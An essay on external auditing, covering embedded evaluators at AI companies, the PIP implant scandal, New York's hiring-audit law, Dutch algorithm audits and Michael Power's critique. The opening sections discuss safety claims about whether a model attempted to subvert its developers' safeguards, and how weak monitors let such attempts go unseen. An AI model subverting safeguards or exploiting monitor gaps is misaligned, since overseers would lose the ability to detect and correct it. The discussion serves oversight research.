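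Readers still can't check most of the work. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement for the main conclusion.

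Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that apart from exceptions noted in the text, no company redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. Research speed may be a more sensitive subject, because competitors can also use the best evidence about it to speed up their own research.

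### Scope and independence

*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) makes the strongest argument for this kind of access. Outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. But a model can do serious harm while the company is still training it or using it internally. The Hugging Face incident arose at such an early stage, so a test of the final version couldn't have caught it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which nobody can learn by sending prompts.

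By this argument, Transluce's agreement has a serious gap, since Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The board's committee will see those results, which may help OpenAI correct a fault, but outsiders will have no evidence about the fault. Transluce says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's role resembles contract work, because its main readers are OpenAI's researchers.

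*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of their employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and notes that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, whom a bank cannot dismiss.

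Gyges wrote this before METR's November reports. Friendship with Anthropic's staff would make METR more likely to approve of the company, so it weakens METR's favourable conclusions but not its objections. The point about authority is harder to answer, because an assessor who depends on an invitation may hesitate to publish something that could end its access, and readers can't tell from the report whether this affected what it published. A legal right of access would remove this problem, and the AI Office already has one for evaluating models on the EU market.

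### Safety cases and levels of assurance

Assessors also need to know what they are supposed to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them. This is close to a safety case. Apollo's work at OpenAI will examine four claims:

1. Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers' safeguards.
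2. Demanding tests do not lead the model to do so.
3. The model has not tried it during internal use.
4. The company could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at subversion. If the monitors have a 20% chance of noticing each one, independently of the others, the chance that they miss all ten is about 11%. If the chance of noticing each one is 2%, the chance that they miss all ten is about 82%, and a clean log is very weak evidence that no attempts took place. A safety case would show this dependence, whereas a system card might list the two results in separate chapters.

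In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready for such verification, because companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, would rather have assessors look for new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other scientists could then judge both the risk and the assessors, and companies could learn from each other's methods, which they rarely share in private.

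Apollo's and Cotra's proposals suit different questions. An assessor can test the claim "No model attempted subversion during internal use" against logs, at least if the monitoring works. The claim "The risk of losing control is acceptable" is too vague to test that way, and an assessor who simply endorsed it would only add another opinion to the company's. Both approaches lose much of their value for the public if the company redacts the evidence.

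A grade could show readers how thorough an assessment was. On the four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, METR's work at Anthropic seems closest to level 2, because METR spent months there, conducted interviews and examined internal data. Transluce's six weeks with selected tests are probably closer to level 1. But a single grade for a whole company would be misleading. METR's in-depth study of the speed of Anthropic's research, for example, provides little evidence about whether a thief could steal the company's models. Each grade should therefore apply to a particular claim, and it should be lower where the assessor had to rely on the company's word.

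## When the papers are in order and the system is not

Paper compliance means that the documents satisfy the requirements but the system does not. The term applies whether or not anyone intended that result. An assessor who has to rely on a company's word can approve a bad product because its file is complete and convincing.

Suppose the recruitment company's file reports a ratio of 0.88 for a version whose true ratio is 0.72. The company has committed fraud if a manager invented the figure, but has made an honest error if the testing script miscounted the men. Paper compliance is also possible when every statement in the file is true. For example, the file might contain only the test showing that the model never receives an applicant's name or sex, which a hurried reader might accept as proof of fairness.

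Fraud can also occur without paper compliance, for example if a manager backdates the approval of a system that treats women fairly. The opposite of paper compliance is a sound system with poor documentation, such as a fair system whose test log the developers lost. An auditor harms the provider by rejecting that system and harms the applicants by accepting a paper-compliant one.

| | The system meets the requirement | The system does not |
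|---|---|---|
| **The documents satisfy it** | Compliance | Paper compliance |
| **The documents do not** | Sound system with poor papers | Visible failure |

### The PIP breast implants

One of the best-documented cases concerns breast implants. The case is relevant to AI because the procedure for notified bodies in Annex VII of the AI Act resembles the EU's old rules for medical devices.

The French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) appointed the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. TÜV first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval three times. In 2004 it also certified the design of the implants. The design file specified a silicone gel made by Nusil. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), French inspectors found in March 2010 that many implants contained a different gel, and criminal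 investigators established that PIP had been using it since October 2002.

TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never ordered an inspection of the implants. Before each visit, PIP switched production to the certified process and hid all traces of the industrial silicone gel it otherwise used, according to the Bundesgerichtshof (Germany's federal court) in *VII ZR 151/18* (2020). A manufacturer that can prepare like this will pass whether or not it normally follows its documented process. The likelihood ratio of a successful visit is then close to 1, so eight successful visits are hardly better evidence than one.

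PIP deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its database but did not alter the figures for Nusil gel, which showed purchases falling sharply from 2002 and stopping entirely in 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the previous three years together. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department but did not act on the discrepancy. The French courts found that an unannounced visit would have exposed the substitution, because staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. Asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered would have confirmed the problem.

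An auditor of the recruitment company could make a similar comparison. Suppose the company pays its supplier for each CV that the language model processes. The test report of 20 June covers 10,000 applications, but the supplier's invoices for the whole testing period list only 3,000. Either the company extracted the facts from the other 7,000 earlier, or the test did not take place as described. The auditor can ask which without knowing machine learning, and can check the invoices against the supplier's own copies.

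In TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), the certifier replies that a sophisticated fraud deceived it along with everyone else. PIP had shown TÜV's auditors design files, batch files and manufacturing instructions for the approved gel. TÜV adds that its role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products, and that the criminal courts recognised it as a victim. It also argued before the Cour de cassation that comparing gel purchases with implant production would have been complicated, since PIP held stocks and bought many other materials, some of them also from Nusil. Stocks could explain a year of low purchases, but a year with no purchases and unusually high production was reason enough to ask about the mismatch.

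### What a notified body has to check

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance on EU law, and it answered in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

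The Court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but did have a duty "to be alert". If there was evidence that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also held that the purpose of involving notified bodies in the procedure is to protect the devices' end users, but left it to national law to decide when a careless body owes them compensation.

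This rule is weak because the duty to investigate begins only with warning signs, and someone committing fraud tries to remove them. It also gives auditors an incentive to open fewer records, because an auditor who sees fewer warning signs can more easily claim to have had no reason to act.

Later judgments depended heavily on what the auditors had seen. The Court of Justice relied on a German account in which TÜV had never inspected business records. The French courts found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department. They therefore considered the missing gel an obvious anomaly that the auditors should have noticed at their audit of 24 to 26 November 2004.

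In Germany, the Bundesgerichtshof decided in 2020 that patients had no claim under TÜV's contract with PIP, but that a claim in tort, the law on wrongful harm, was possible. It sent the case back to the lower court. In France, an appeal court ordered TÜV in 2021 to compensate more than 13,000 women, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). In May 2023, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties. But it overturned the award because the appeal court had held TÜV responsible for implants from April 2001, before the fraud began. The appeal court in Lyon has to reconsider the damages.

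A second ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), criticises the auditors' conduct. They had found significant and recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling. They played these down, recommended that PIP keep its certificate, and grew steadily closer to the company. So even without the purchase records, they had reasons to make a surprise visit.

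The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices now requires unannounced audits at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for periodic audits but doesn't mention unannounced ones.

### Missing bias audits in New York City

PIP had an impressive file. In New York, the difficulty was that most employers had published nothing, and nobody could tell what this meant.

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, and must publish the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates ratios much like the recruitment company's 0.88. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published 0.72 would have met this law's requirement, though it might still be violating laws against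 discrimination.

The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators then checked 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit.

The study could not conclude from this that many employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose three employers have published nothing, so their websites look the same. One uses no such software, another gives the score the same weight as an interview, and the third always follows the score and is breaking the law.

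The study's count doesn't show how many employers broke the law by not publishing an audit. The number could be anywhere from zero, if the law covered only the 18 employers with reports, to 373, if it covered all 391.

The published reports may also be unrepresentative. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool falls outside the law, since rejected applicants could use the published figure in court. If many employers reason this way, the published audits will make hiring software look fairer than it is.

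The state Comptroller's auditors later examined the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. In a December 2025 report, they called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also criticised how the city handled complaints and found mistakes in its compliance reviews. According to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reproduces, the city had particular trouble spotting breaches when employers had not disclosed their use of AI or published an audit.

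The city also seems to have missed problems it could have seen. An IT company's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the city reviewed 32 companies and flagged one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. It also reports only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants are unlikely to complain about software they don't know exists. The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

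### Dutch audits of government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending and performance, had the access that New York's students lacked. In its first study of algorithms, in 2021, it looked for the evidence behind one claim that an algorithm complied with the relevant standards. The responsible minister had neither information on the algorithm's quality nor the documents behind the claim, and referred the auditors to the supplier. The algorithm may have been good, but the government was vouching for it without being able to tell. Any organisation that buys AI and leaves the evidence with the seller runs the same risk.

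The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An audit of 9 algorithms used by the Dutch government* (2022) applied the framework from the earlier study to nine algorithms that agencies were using. Three met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance and effects, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access.

Some of these faults, such as access for people who shouldn't have it, are hard to find in a policy document. A policy can restrict access to five employees while forty have working passwords, and an auditor finds the other 35 in the list of accounts. Still, the Court's result for nine algorithms can't be generalised to all government algorithms. Even if the Court had picked the nine at random, the share of all government algorithms that met the requirements could have been anywhere between about 7% and 70%.

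In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the State Secretary for Digitisation responded to the findings by promising to work with the agencies on the shortcomings and to report to parliament.

A broader survey in 2024 suggests that the problem persisted. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024) reports that seventy government organisations listed 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them still experimental. NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024) reports that at least 120 were in use, and that the organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks in almost half of these cases. The survey covers many more systems than the 2022 audit but relies on self-reporting, so it is weaker evidence about any one system. The true position may be worse, since organisations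 have little reason to understate how careful they were.

### The accusations against Delve

A 2026 dispute concerns Delve, an American start-up whose software helps companies obtain information security reports and certificates. In March, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company, in *Delve*, of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions for auditors who approved them without proper checks.

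Delve disputes this. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company attributes the similarities between its customers' reports to standard industry templates. The article also reports that several customers have announced that they are moving to competitors. The coverage shows that the accusation had consequences, but does not establish that it is true.

Delve's explanation is reasonable for shared wording, since two honest reports on similar companies may well have whole paragraphs in common. But a template would not explain shared facts, for example if two customers' reports both stated that an auditor had interviewed the same number of employees on the same dates. A customer with doubts about any certifier can ask for the evidence behind a few statements and speak to the auditor who signed the report. This is worth doing because companies that rely on a flawed certificate may themselves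 be liable, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

### Michael Power's critique

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, offered a general explanation for such cases in *The Audit Society* (1997). Outsiders who can't judge the quality of an organisation's work ask for an audit. The auditor needs something to check at a reasonable cost, so the organisation creates procedures and records for the purpose. The auditor then examines the organisation's controls more than the work itself. Over time, the organisation learns which records satisfy auditors and puts its effort into producing them, and the audit reassures everyone whether or not the work has improved.

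Power described two ways this can go wrong. One is decoupling, in which a separate department handles the audit while everyone else carries on as before. At the recruitment company, a compliance officer might write the whole file without the developers ever reading it. The other is colonisation, in which people change their work to suit the audit. The developers might keep improving the ratio reported in the file, which covers the whole shortlist, and ignore the first ten names, which are the ones recruiters read.

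PIP fits Power's idea of decoupling almost literally, with one manufacturing process for visitors and another for customers. New York's law shows a milder version of the problem, because an employer can satisfy it by publishing a ratio, however bad. But neither case proves that auditing itself is at fault. TÜV's audits might have worked if the auditors had compared two figures, which is an argument for better audits. Regulators also can't use Power's theory to work out how often audits fail, since the cases that become famous are the failures.

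Defenders of documentation can reply that records are useful even when they mislead. They deter deception, because a false statement in a signed file is easier to punish than a vague promise, and they help to assign blame afterwards. PIP's file specified Nusil gel, which gave inspectors in 2010 something to compare the implants with. Because the purchase records survived, the French courts could identify the audit at which TÜV should have noticed the fraud. PIP's managers were also convicted of aggravated deception and fraud.

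The cases support what this reply says about blame better than what it says about deterrence. PIP kept up the deception for more than seven years despite the risk of prosecution, and the convictions did nothing for the women who already had the implants. Deterrence may have worked on other manufacturers, but court cases would not record the frauds it prevented.

Power's critique and the reply to it together suggest that an auditor should look for records that were kept for some purpose other than the audit. Such records are harder to falsify consistently than a report written for an auditor. PIP misled TÜV's auditors with batch files prepared for them, but the purchase records it kept to run the business revealed the deception. For the recruitment company, records of this kind include the supplier's invoices, the developers' messages about a failed test and the employers' support requests.

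### Matching the remedy to the failure

More paperwork would not have prevented most of these failures. For each failure, the table lists a check that probably would have revealed it and the equivalent check for an AI provider.

| Failure | Remedy | In the recruitment example |
|---|---|---|
| PIP changed its production before every visit | Unannounced visits | The auditor reads the model's hash on an employer's server without warning |
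| PIP bought too little approved gel for its implants | Comparison with an outsider's records | The auditor compares the test report with the supplier's invoices |
| Nobody tested the implants TÜV had certified | Independent tests of products already sold | A regulator sends its own test applications through an employer's system |
| TÜV's auditors played down what they had found | Auditors whom the manufacturer neither chooses nor pays | A regulator assigns the auditor and pays from a common fund |
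| A missing audit in New York could be lawful | A yearly declaration from every employer | The employer states that it uses the software or why the law does not apply |
| New York's reviewers overlooked problems | A second review of a sample | Another official rechecks every tenth file |
| A Dutch minister referred auditors to the supplier | A contractual right to the evidence, and the buyer's own tests | The employer obtains the test log before it signs |

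Unannounced checks should be cheaper for software than for a factory. If the recruitment company showed auditors a fair version but ran a worse one at an employer on nine days out of ten, three unannounced checks on random days would all miss the worse version about once in a thousand cases, while an announced check might miss it every time. The regulator would still need its own test applications, in case the company's test is faulty.

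The declaration would solve the particular problem in New York. If every employer had to file one, failing to file would be a breach, and a false statement would be easier to punish than a missing web page. It would add paperwork for thousands of employers that use no such software, though they would need to write only a single sentence.

Payment is the hardest problem, because manufacturers chose and paid their notified body under the old device rules, and providers will do the same under the AI Act. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) gives unusually good evidence that this matters, from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there usually hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of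 the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether a ranking is fair. A regulator that assigns auditors by lot may send one who knows little about recruitment software, but it could reduce that risk by drawing from auditors qualified in the field.

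Liability can also make auditors careful, even if the provider still pays them. In *Regulating certification bodies in the field of medical devices*, Glinski and Rott (2019) examine how tort claims can complement official supervision. They note that French and German courts reached different results in the PIP cases because the EU has not harmonised this part of the law. A certifier that might have to compensate thousands of people has a strong reason to question a missing purchase. But the threat is weak if the outcome depends on the country and takes more than a decade, as it has for the women with PIP implants.
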